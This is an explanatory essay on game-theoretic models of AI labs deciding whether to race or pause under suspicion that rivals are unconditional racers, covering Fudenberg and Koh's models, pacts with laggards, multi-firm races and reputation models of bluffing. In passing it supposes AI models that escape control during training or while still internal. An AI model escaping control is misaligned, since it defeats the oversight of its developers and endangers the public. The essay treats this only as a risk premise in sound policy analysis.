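The labs could instead expect all cautious labs to stop at the same moment. Each is then tempted to race on until it hears that the other has really stopped. Against a cautious rival, waiting brings W instead of 1/r. Against a racer, it brings R instead of S₀. Stopping with the rival is at least as good as waiting when

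(ℓ/r + S₀)/(1 + ℓ) ≥ (ℓW + R)/(1 + ℓ), or ℓ ≥ (R − S₀)/(1/r − W).

Both thresholds have the same numerator, R − S₀, which is what a lab loses by stopping beside a racer and equals 0.44 in the example. The denominator is what the lab gains if its rival turns out to be cautious, which is 2.07 for stopping first and 4.55 for stopping together. The threshold odds that the rival is cautious are therefore about 0.211 for stopping first, or a 17.4 percent chance, and about 0.096 for stopping together, or an 8.7 percent chance.

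### Low, medium and high trust

When trust is below the lower threshold, both labs race forever in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. The first lab to stop would have to do so without news that the other had stopped. At this level of trust, a lab without that news always does better by waiting for it than by stopping, so neither lab stops first.

Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other. If each expects a cautious rival to stop now, each does best to stop now too. If neither expects the other to stop without news, both race forever. Neither learns anything about the other as they race, because a cautious lab waiting for news behaves exactly like a racer.

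Above the upper threshold, endless racing by every cautious lab is no longer an equilibrium, because a cautious lab that expected it would do better to stop first. Some chance of an endless race can remain, because each lab may hold out in the hope that the other will stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cautious labs race forever with probability at most (upper threshold/ℓ)². The ratio is squared because both labs must hold out. If one lab were more likely to hold out than this ratio, the other would be confident enough that its pause would be answered to stop first, and the race would end.

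With a two-year lag, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the rival is a racer | Odds that it is cautious | Trust | Chance that two cautious labs race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | High | At most 5 in a million |
| 10% | 9 | High | At most 1 in 1,800 |
| 50% | 1 | High | At most 4.4% |
| 80% | 0.25 | High | At most 71% |
| 85% | 0.18 | Medium | Zero in one equilibrium, 100% in another |
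| 95% | 0.05 | Low | 100% |

So a one percent suspicion almost never makes two cautious labs race forever, but it does not protect them from an actual racer. If the rival is one, the hazard continues after the cautious lab stops, and the disaster arrives after a year on average. Until then, the cautious lab also gives up part of its profits, so its position is worth 0.74 instead of 1.18.

The limit on endless racing doesn't rule out a long race either. Fudenberg and Koh note that cautious labs can also stop together later. Suppose each lab sees a one percent chance that the other is a racer, and expects a cautious rival to stop one year from now. Waiting is worth about 4.9 to a lab, while stopping first today is worth about 4.3, so both wait. There is a 63 percent chance that the disaster arrives before they stop. To avoid a long race, even two labs that trust each other almost completely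 must also expect the stop to come early.

### Where a small doubt matters

A small doubt about the rival matters more when detection is barely fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. If ω is 0.07, just above 1/15, detection takes a little over fourteen years on average. Stopping first is then worth 1.197 against a cautious rival, compared with 1.176 for an endless race, a gain of only 0.02. The loss from stopping beside a racer is still 0.44. A lab therefore needs odds of about 21 to 1 that its rival is cautious before it will stop first, so endless racing is again an equilibrium once the chance of a racer is above about 4.5 percent.

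Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem assumes that ω is at least β, which is 0.25 in the example. Their online appendix extends the three zones to slower detection. With ω at 0.07, the lower threshold is about 0.074, so stopping together remains an equilibrium unless the chance of a racer exceeds about 93 percent. The 4.5 percent chance of a racer makes an endless race possible, but the labs can avoid it if each expects the other to stop.

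At this detection rate, a one percent doubt raises the limit on the chance that two cautious labs race for ever from 5 in a million to about 1 in 22. But the effect is this large only in a narrow range of detection rates. To rule out an endless race, ω has to be above 0.0667 when the labs have no doubts, 0.0674 when the chance of a racer is one percent, and 0.14 when it is 50 percent. A one percent doubt raises the required speed of detection by about one percent, and an even chance of a racer roughly doubles it.

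A small doubt can also disrupt a joint stop when detection is very fast. If the average detection lag is less than about eight hours, a lab that sees a one percent chance that its rival is a racer would rather wait to see the rival stop than stop at the same moment. This should do little harm, since either lab can stop first and expect the other to follow within hours.

### Why faster detection cuts both ways

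Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because a cautious rival responds sooner. It also makes waiting to verify more attractive, because a lab that keeps racing after its rival has stopped runs the risk for less time. As detection improves, the threshold for stopping first therefore falls and the one for stopping together rises.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 that the rival is cautious, a probability of about 8 percent. If news of a pause takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, endless racing is the only equilibrium, because the labs would rather wait to verify than stop together, but the news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and an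 endless race is no longer certain.

An inspection system that cut the average lag from three years to one could therefore take away these labs' only chance of avoiding an endless race. Cutting the lag much further would help, but even with instant news, the limit still allows two cautious labs with odds of 0.09 to race forever up to 30 percent of the time.

When news takes less than about thirteen months to arrive, the threshold for stopping together is above the threshold for stopping first, and the medium zone disappears. A lab whose trust lies between the two thresholds would stop first if it expected its rival to hold out, but would wait if it expected its rival to stop now. The race then ends early only if one lab stops first and the other follows.

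This is a problem for labs that are already deeply suspicious. In the example, better detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both labs stop, leaving only racing, if the odds against a racer are between about 0.074 and 0.132. That corresponds to a chance of a racer between about 88 and 93 percent. Labs that put the chance at one percent are far below that range, and for them faster detection mostly makes a long wait less likely.

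### Why the arms-race model gives a different answer

In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, if one percent of players are racers, everyone can end up racing. The result differs in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* partly because every cautious lab there has the same payoffs, so there are none of the almost-racers who spread fear in the arms-race model.

This difference matters even without detection. When ω is close to zero, a lab has almost no chance of getting a response, as in a single simultaneous choice. With a one percent chance of a racer, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing for ever, as in the simplest stag hunt with two types of lab. Having only one kind of cautious lab preserves the equilibrium in which both stop, and detection then removes the one in which both race for ever.

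Labs that are almost racers could make a joint stop harder in this model too. Suppose one lab thinks the hazard is 0.501, barely above the 0.5 threshold at which its own progress raises its profits. With a two-year lag, it would stop at the same time as its rival only if it thought the odds were just over 100 to 1 that the rival was not a racer. A one percent suspicion gives odds of 99 to 1, so this lab would wait, and a rival that expected it to wait might wait as well. But the lab would still stop once it heard that its rival had stopped, and it would even stop first if it expected its rival to wait for news. Fear could therefore delay a joint stop without spreading until every lab raced forever, although Fudenberg and Koh do not solve a version with many kinds of cautious lab.

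Restraint is also more valuable when rivals can respond to it, because a lab that stops in *Racing to Ruin* changes what a cautious rival will do next. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a similar effect in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Firms in that model may also keep racing because their rivals are racing, even after the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative.

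The losses also differ. For a player in the arms-race model, being the only one unarmed is much worse than a mutual arms race. For a lab in *Racing to Ruin*, racing beside a racer is already so bad that it loses only another 0.44 by stopping, while a successful joint stop brings 10. With a two-year lag, a lab will join a simultaneous stop even if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival is a racer, whereas the cautious lab in the earlier table stopped cooperating when that chance reached one third. A lab that expected a racing rival to take all its business, or to use its lead against it, would accept a much lower chance of facing a racer than the labs in this example.

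Each lab in *Racing to Ruin* also knows the other's prior. A real lab that underestimates its rival's suspicion could stop and find that the rival has decided to wait for proof. The rival would still stop once it learned that the first lab had stopped, but the first lab would have lost time and profits while the danger continued.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The thresholds change a good deal with the hazard. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 1, with a two-year lag and the other numbers unchanged, endless racing is the only equilibrium until the chance that the rival is cautious reaches about 44 percent. A one percent chance of a racer is still far too small to cause an endless race. But labs that see a 50 percent chance that the other is a racer would be only slightly above the threshold, while with a hazard of 1 they would be well above it.

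The part of the model that includes racers also assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard rose as technology advanced, labs might not want to stop at first but strongly want to later, and they would have to survive the early part of the race to get there. In the formula, the required detection rate falls as the hazard rises, so labs that see no point in stopping first today could see one as development becomes more dangerous.

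A lab in this model must also think the danger is very high before it becomes cautious, because it counts only its own profits. If its progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, it wants a joint stop only when the hazard is above 0.5 per year, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. A less worried lab keeps developing even after its rival stops. A lab that also cared about harm to others would become cautious at a lower hazard.

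A successful response is much easier with only two labs. Suppose instead that there are five cautious labs. Each stops as soon as it hears that one has stopped, and a stopped lab's profits shrink at the same rate as before while any other lab continues. The danger then lasts until the slowest of the other four has heard. With an average lag of two years, stopping first is worth about 1.08, less than the 1.18 from endless racing, even if nobody suspects a racer. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the average lag would have to be less than about 21 months, compared with almost fifteen years for two labs.

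The labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also equally advanced and equally vulnerable, so its thresholds do not apply directly to a race between a clear leader and a laggard. A laggard may be less willing to stop when the leader does, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

The paper's online appendix examines two other kinds of risk, but only for labs that immediately see when another lab stops and know there are no racers. In one version, each additional lab at the frontier adds to the danger. The paper's upper limit on the technology then depends on the hazard a single lab would create alone. If much of the danger comes from having several labs at the frontier, that limit can be well beyond the point where the total hazard overtakes the growth in profits.

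In the other version, stopping development keeps the hazard at the level it has reached but does not remove it. If the hazard is constant, a lab gains no safety by stopping, and the paper's limit on the technology is infinite. The limit is also infinite if the hazard grows exponentially at a rate below α.

For AI, the most important assumption may be that a joint stop removes all the danger. If the danger comes mainly from training a model that escapes control, most of it could end when training ends. If existing models can help people build weapons, or have already been widely copied, a pause would leave much of the danger in place. The example's value of 10 for a joint stop depends on this assumption, and a lower value would make cautious labs less willing to stop when another lab might keep racing.

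Permanent stopping is a strong assumption too. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, but a lab that pauses training may keep its staff and computers. If labs could restart easily, a lab that stopped and then discovered its rival was a racer would lose less. News of a stop would also be less reassuring, because the rival might start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, labs can slow down and speed up at any time, and their existing technology can remain dangerous during a pause.

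## Should a cautious lab slow down when a rival will not?

If the rival really is an unconditional racer, it won't slow down in return, so a cautious lab should slow down only if doing so benefits it anyway. In the model where stopping is permanent, slowing down never benefited the lab, because the labs started level and the racer kept the danger going by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a different answer for a lab that is ahead.

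This newer model has no uncertainty about types, so each lab knows the other's payoffs. In the main version, each also sees every move the other makes. The model can therefore show how a lab should treat a rival it knows will race, but applying it to a rival that only might race takes further inference.

### A race against safety research

At every moment, each of two labs chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). At full speed, a lab gains one unit of capability per unit of time.

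Safety research and the institutions that manage AI also progress, at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1 that neither lab controls. Their progress sets a safety threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced lab is at or below this threshold. Above it, both labs face a risk of disaster at a rate that may be constant or may grow with the distance between the leading technology and the threshold. During a pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the leading technology. A lab is "pacing" when it stays exactly at the threshold by advancing at speed g.

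As in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and r is the discount rate. Here α is larger than β, so both labs profit if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a lab always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, two level labs race up to the safety threshold and then move along it. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worth the lost growth. A lab that has fallen behind races until it draws level. The leader may slow down and wait for the other lab, race a little further and then wait, or never wait.

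### When slowing pays against a certain racer

Take two labs that are level at the threshold, each with a current profit of 1. If both pace for ever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race for ever, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ). Here λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make the race worth exactly what it is worth with the true, possibly rising, hazard. Joint pacing is better when

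λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the labs give up by pacing. Each lab advances more slowly by 1 − g, which reduces its profit growth by α per unit of capability but adds back β per unit because its rival is slower too.

A lab facing an unconditional racer doesn't get that saving. If it is ahead and slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, while the rival keeps eating into its profits as before. The leader therefore gains by slowing only when

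λ > (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows:

| Effective hazard | Two cautious labs that start level at the threshold | A leader at the threshold facing a certain racer |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Cannot keep pacing for ever | Races |
| Between the cutoffs | May pace or race, depending on what each expects | Races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Can pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium | Slows down until the racer draws level |

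Fudenberg and Koh's worked example is in the middle row. They set α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The true hazard starts at zero and rises as the labs move away from the threshold. If the labs race, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 80 percent.

One lab starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows down, a racing rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing until then and racing afterward is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader should therefore race, although slowing first would reduce this value by only 1.5 percent. With an effective hazard of 1.1, the same formulas give 0.327 for slowing and 0.323 for racing, so the leader should slow down.

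Even then, the leader only postpones the danger. No disaster can happen while it holds the frontier at the threshold, but once the racer draws level, the racer sets the frontier whatever the cautious lab does. Slowing further would reduce the cautious lab's profits without making anyone safer, so it races too. In this model, slowing down improves safety only while a lab is ahead, so a lab that starts level with a racer or behind it should race however high the hazard.

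Fudenberg and Koh's example uses illustrative numbers with no unit of time. If the rates are yearly, the labs are very impatient and value a profit one year away at 5 percent of the same profit today. Rates per decade are more plausible and imply a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a lead of one year.

A lab loses less by slowing down when safety research is faster. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5. A leader facing a constant hazard of 0.9 should then slow down even if its rival is certain to race. If the hazard grows with distance, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because the labs move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the change still favours pacing overall. But when the hazard grows in proportion to distance, always racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

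Whether labs pause also depends on where they start. With the example's numbers, two evenly matched labs above the threshold would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 1.3 units of time. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would wait no more than about 0.12 units. Beyond those limits, they prefer to keep racing because the danger during the pause and the growth they would forgo are too great.

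### If the lab is not sure

A leader that only suspects its rival will race unconditionally can use the same formulas, although Fudenberg and Koh do not take this step. In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The rival races while it is behind whether or not it is cautious, so the leader learns nothing about which type it faces until the rival draws level. The leader's plan is worth about 0.370 if the rival then paces and 0.3396 if it keeps racing.

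The leader therefore gains about 0.025 by slowing down if the rival is cautious and loses about 0.005 if the rival is a racer. It should slow down unless it thinks the chance that the rival is a racer is above about 83 percent. This assumes that a cautious rival would pace after catching up, and that the leader would see at once if the rival didn't.

A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to slow. Above a lead of about 0.29, it would rather race for ever than start pacing at once, even with a rival it trusts completely, because it would have to hold back for too long before the rival caught up. A large lead gives a lab time for safety, as people often assume, but here only if the danger is high enough to justify slowing even against a racer. Otherwise the leader slows only to reach a joint arrangement, which is too far off when the rival is far behind.

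### The threat to race again

Between the two cutoffs, level labs can pace because each knows that if either departs from the threshold, both will race for ever. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to racing in this range. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, labs can keep up permanent pacing exactly when each prefers joint pacing to a joint race at every point along the way. Like other such threats, this one works only between cautious labs.

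It also depends on detecting the breach. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may be further ahead than its products suggest. In another version of the model, new technology becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the lab deploys it and it starts to affect profits and danger. A lab that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead because both labs then race at the same speed.

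With a constant hazard and the example's other numbers, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. A lag of 0.61 is about seven months if the unit is a year, or six years if it is a decade. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 1, pacing survives any lag, because a lab would not want to speed up even if its rival never responded.

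Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They may understate the problem, since they assume a model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If a model can escape or do damage while still internal, the danger starts before anyone outside the lab knows about it.

Their calculation of the lag assumes that both labs are certainly cautious. A one percent doubt can be added by supposing that a racer races from the start and that a cautious lab paces until it finds out. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level labs can then agree to pace up to the following levels of suspicion:

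| Lag | Highest chance of a racer at which a cautious lab still paces |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.59 | 1% |
| 0.61 | 0% |

If a cautious lab sees its rival's moves without a lag, suspecting that the rival will race regardless does no harm, because the lab can pace and follow at once if the rival races. With a long lag, the lab may fall well behind before it notices, and it can never catch up. A one percent doubt by itself shortens the longest tolerable lag by only about 3 percent, from 0.61 to 0.59, but a lab already close to that limit can tolerate almost no suspicion. These figures extend Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and are not a result they prove. Racing remains an equilibrium in all these cases.

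### Should a lab that cannot win stop?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a lab that is behind should always race, but the online essay *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* recommends the opposite. The essay imagines two developers racing to superintelligence. Whoever gets there first either controls the world or loses control of an AI that kills everybody, and a pause by the leader makes losing control less likely. The essay argues that if the laggard is going to lose anyway, it may as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful.

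The essay sets four conditions for the laggard. First, the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds. Second, the leader won't voluntarily slow down enough to be overtaken. Third, the laggard would rather survive under the leader's rule than die. Fourth, the first developer to finish takes everything.

If the laggard pauses, the leader should pause too, provided that it would know about any restart, it could stay ahead by restarting at the same time, and no new technical approach could let the laggard overtake it. The leader doesn't have to believe that the laggard will stay paused, since it can resume whenever the laggard does. How long it waits depends on how many months of delay it will accept for a given reduction in risk.

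The fourth condition for the laggard explains most of the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. Their model has no finish line, and a lab in second place still earns more by having better technology, so it has a reason to race even if it never leads. Their leader also slows down in the hope that the rival will catch up and join it, whereas the essay's leader slows down because the rival has given up.

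The laggard's choice also depends heavily on how sure it is that it can't win. Suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of losing control, which a pause would cut to 10 percent, and the laggard sees an even chance that the leader would pause too if the laggard stopped. Suppose also that the laggard values a safe defeat half as much as a safe victory, gives death no value, and would run the same 20 percent risk if it won. Stopping is then better only if the laggard's chance of winning is below about 6 percent. If it sees only a one in ten chance that the leader would follow, the limit falls to just over 1 percent. If the leader is an unconditional racer, stopping achieves nothing, so any chance of winning is a reason to continue.

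The essay concedes that a laggard might catch up by luck, that a second-rate superintelligence could be valuable for defence, and that a laggard might regard the leader as worse than extinction. It also extends the argument to many developers, where all but one would have to stop, and says this would be much harder. In May 2026 the author added a note giving up most of the argument, because AI progress might not be smooth enough for the developers' positions to stay so clear and a short pause would probably not be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

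Formal work partly supports this idea. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, observe that competitors who learn they are far behind may stop competing for the prize, which lowers the risk, while a competitor who overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. So accurate information about who is ahead can reduce risk when one competitor is far behind, but information that makes the race look closer than it is can increase it.

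### Paying the laggard to hold back

A leader could also make it worthwhile for a rival to stop. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact between two states in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

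In the model, each state builds up ordinary AI knowledge that brings immediate benefits, and any discovery might be a transformative AI. The state that finds it first gains in every later period, and the other loses. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to competing permanently.

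Under the pact, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. But the pact works only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example, a state that researches has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. The pact then works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing.

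Lower stakes make this pact harder to reach. When Stafford and Trager make losing a quarter as bad, no gap between leader and laggard makes the pact possible, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to offer the laggard enough to drop out. But if the ordinary benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being offered anything.

Sharing technology can keep a laggard from racing when cash payments would fail. A laggard that takes cash and does no research falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before then. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can unravel from the end back to the beginning. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

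Neither side needs perfect inspection. A laggard that can research in secret may still decide not to, because research is expensive and an accident would expose it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can hand over a fixed amount on a schedule. Both arrangements work only in some cases, which Stafford and Trager identify by computation.

An unconditional racer would take the technology offered under the pact and keep researching. If the leader can see this research, it can end the pact before losing much. Otherwise, it may keep helping the rival it fears most. The pact therefore suits a laggard that races for gain but works poorly with one that would race whatever it was offered. It also doesn't slow down the leader, who continues towards transformative AI alone.

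Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which nuclear powers promised to help other states with civilian nuclear energy. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on that promise before giving up the option. The effect on proliferation is less clear. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries given civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite a historian who denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade. The treaty therefore shows that states will bargain in this way, but not how much restraint the bargain produces.

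### More than one rival

Each leading lab has several rivals, so small suspicions about each one add up. If each of ten rivals has a 2 percent chance of being an unconditional racer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is a racer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, a lab would have to put each rival's chance at about 0.2 percent.

The cautious lab that chose once, at the beginning, raced if it put the chance of a racing rival above one third. If one racer among many rivals would harm it as much as a lone racing rival, it would pass that threshold with 21 rivals that each had a 2 percent chance of being a racer, or with eight at 5 percent. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they probably are not. Labs in the same country answer to the same government and often the same investors, so they are more likely to all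 be racers or all not be. For a given suspicion of each lab, that lowers the chance that at least one is a racer. A racer far behind the frontier also matters less, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it would add nothing to the danger until it reached the frontier.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models labs that each decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a lab more likely to win, but if the loosest lab passes an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium where labs do not randomise, all of them choose the same restrictions, and only the most reckless lab's preferences determine which levels are possible. If that lab is an unconditional racer with no restrictions, the others do best to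 drop theirs.

Extra rivals have one good effect in this model. With more competitors, a lab that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, so it has less reason to loosen them. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, this incentive is more than 60 percent smaller with ten labs than with two. However, that comparison assumes that the most reckless lab's preferences stay the same as labs are added. In practice, each added lab also raises the chance that at least one will race unconditionally, which is enough to create the danger.

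*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less hopeful result than Polborn's earlier model. Tighter restrictions had no direct cost in the earlier model, but here firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so spending more on safety leaves less for speed. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

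Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though their expected value is negative. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 50, and all firms are equally likely to win. With two firms, each expects to gain 80/2 − 10, or 30. With eight, each expects to gain nothing, and with ten, each expects to lose 2. But a firm that quits while the others continue expects to lose 10, because it still bears the risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the prize.

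These firms look like unconditional racers from outside, but all of them would be glad if the race ended. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as saying they "may as well participate". A cautious lab that sees ten rivals racing cannot conclude that any of them would refuse a joint pause. The same researchers also find that a government-backed project that puts safety first could make private firms more careful, even though it adds another competitor.

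Most of these models leave out the game of chicken, in which a second racer adds so much danger that a lab does better to give way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay with a simple model of two developers, makes the usual assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Under that assumption, pausing against a racer is better than racing only if catastrophe is certain. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that this changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

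For example, suppose victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9, and each AI that anyone builds has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If only the winner's AI can cause one, racing against a racer is worth −1.8 and pausing is worth −2.6, so a lab should race. If either AI can cause one independently, the chance of catastrophe when both labs race rises to 36 percent. Racing is then worth −3.24 and pausing is still worth −2.6, so the lab should pause. With these payoffs, pausing is better whenever each AI's risk is above about 11 percent.

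## When does it pay to be taken for a racer?

A cautious lab that is sure its rival will race does best to pause, if a second racer would add enough danger. This gives the rival a reason to pass for an unconditional racer, even if it would prefer a joint pause. Economists have analysed such bluffs since the early 1980s, starting with firms that fight price wars to frighten off competitors.

### The chain-store game

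The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with a monopoly in several separate markets. In each market in turn, a new firm decides whether to enter. If it does, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where b is between 0 and 1 and a is larger than 1:

| What happens in one market | Entrant | Store |
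|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| The entrant comes in and the store shares | b | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

If everybody knows these payoffs, the store can't scare off later entrants by fighting early ones. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the store shares and the entrant comes in. A fight in the market before that can't change what happens in the last one, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every market back to the first. Selten called this result the chain-store paradox, since fighting early entrants seems sensible.

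Kreps and Wilson also assume that entrants see a small probability p that the store is "strong", meaning that it enjoys price wars and always fights. This probability is the store's reputation. An ordinary store can protect its reputation by fighting, since sharing a market even once would show that it is not strong.

In the last market an ordinary store shares, so an entrant expects b − p and stays out if p is above b. With two markets left, an ordinary store fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to b. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/b. The entrant stays out if this is above b, or in other words if p is above b². Repeating the step shows that with n markets left, an entrant stays out when

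p > bⁿ.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the store's reputation is one percent. The threshold is 1.6 percent with six markets left and 0.8 percent with seven, so the store deters every entrant while seven or more markets remain. In a chain of 100 markets, the first 94 entrants stay out. The 95th enters because it expects only a 32 percent chance of a fight. With 20 markets left, a reputation of one in a million would be enough to deter entry. If entrants had more to gain, with b at 0.9, a store with a one percent reputation would deter them only while 44 or more markets remained.

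Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result, but entrants in their model are uncertain about something different. No established firm gains directly from a price war, but entrants suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as fighting every entrant. A reputation for fighting is worth more to a firm that is patient and expects many more challenges. As this suspicion approaches zero, price wars become extremely rare, although the prospect of one can still deter entrants.

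Their possible examples include the price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee in the eastern United States, which may have persuaded Procter & Gamble, the owner of Folger's, to stay out of New York. They also mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but concede it is hard to tell whether the companies were trying to deter other newcomers.

Leading AI labs have only a few rivals each, but Kreps and Wilson point out that their analysis also covers a single rival with repeated chances to enter. Deterrence depends on how many decisions are still to come. If the labs expect the next round of training to settle the contest, n is 1 and a one percent suspicion deters almost nobody.

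### What patience guarantees

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) extends this idea to many other games. A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it could get by publicly committing to one action forever, given that opponents respond as well as they can. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes that action, a patient enough player gets nearly this payoff or more in every equilibrium.

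This is because opponents can make only a limited number of mistakes. In the chain-store game with b at 0.5, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If the store then fights, its reputation at least doubles. Starting from one percent, its reputation passes 50 percent by the sixth fight, so a store that always fights meets at most six entrants. If a is 2 and each period is worth 99 percent as much as the one before, the store averages at least 1.82 per period, close to the maximum of 2. If each period is worth only 90 percent as much, this minimum falls to 0.59.

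When players move in turn, opponents may never see what a player would have done, so Levine and Fudenberg have to modify the result. This doesn't hurt the store in the chain-store game, because although an entrant that stays out never sees how the store would respond to entry, the store wants it to stay out.

The result assumes short-sighted opponents, which is a more serious limit for AI labs. Manea's lecture slides *Reputation* describe these opponents as a series of players who each play once, or a single very impatient one. A rival lab or government may be as patient as the bluffer. It may resist even when yielding would be better for now, because it expects the bluffer to give up or fears that yielding once would invite more demands. Kreps and Wilson's second model has a single entrant that may also be tough. Both firms then have reputations to protect and may keep fighting even though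 both are almost sure to lose money in the short run.

A reputation can also fade when opponents have poor information. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, describe a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that opponents eventually learn a player's true type if they see only noisy signals and any signal could follow any action. A firm with a strong reputation is tempted to save money by fighting less, since one ambiguous signal hardly damages that reputation, but opponents learn the firm's type as the signals accumulate. Li and Pei note that the result doesn't establish how long this takes, so a bluff that has to last only a year or two might survive.

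### When neither side will yield

A bluff against an equally patient rival can turn into a contest of stubbornness. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in 2000. Two players bargain, and each may be an obstinate type that makes one demand and never changes it. An ordinary player can imitate an obstinate one, so each waits for the other to give in. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) builds on this work.

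Suppose they are dividing something worth 1, and player 1 demands a share x₁ while player 2 demands x₂. The demands add up to more than 1. If player 1 concedes, it gets 1 − x₂. By waiting it might get x₁, which is x₁ + x₂ − 1 more, but at a discount rate of r the delay costs it r(1 − x₂) per unit of time. Player 1 is indifferent between waiting and conceding only if player 2 concedes at the rate

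r(1 − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Swapping the labels gives the rate for player 1. If each demands 60 percent and r is 0.1 a year, each concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the wait averages about two and a half years. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. This probability, the player's reputation, grows at its concession rate, so it would take 23 years to rise from one percent to certainty.

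Both reputations have to reach certainty at the same time. If player 1's reputation reached it first, an ordinary player 2 would surrender immediately, having no reason to hold out any longer. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but then player 2 would have no reason to wait that long.

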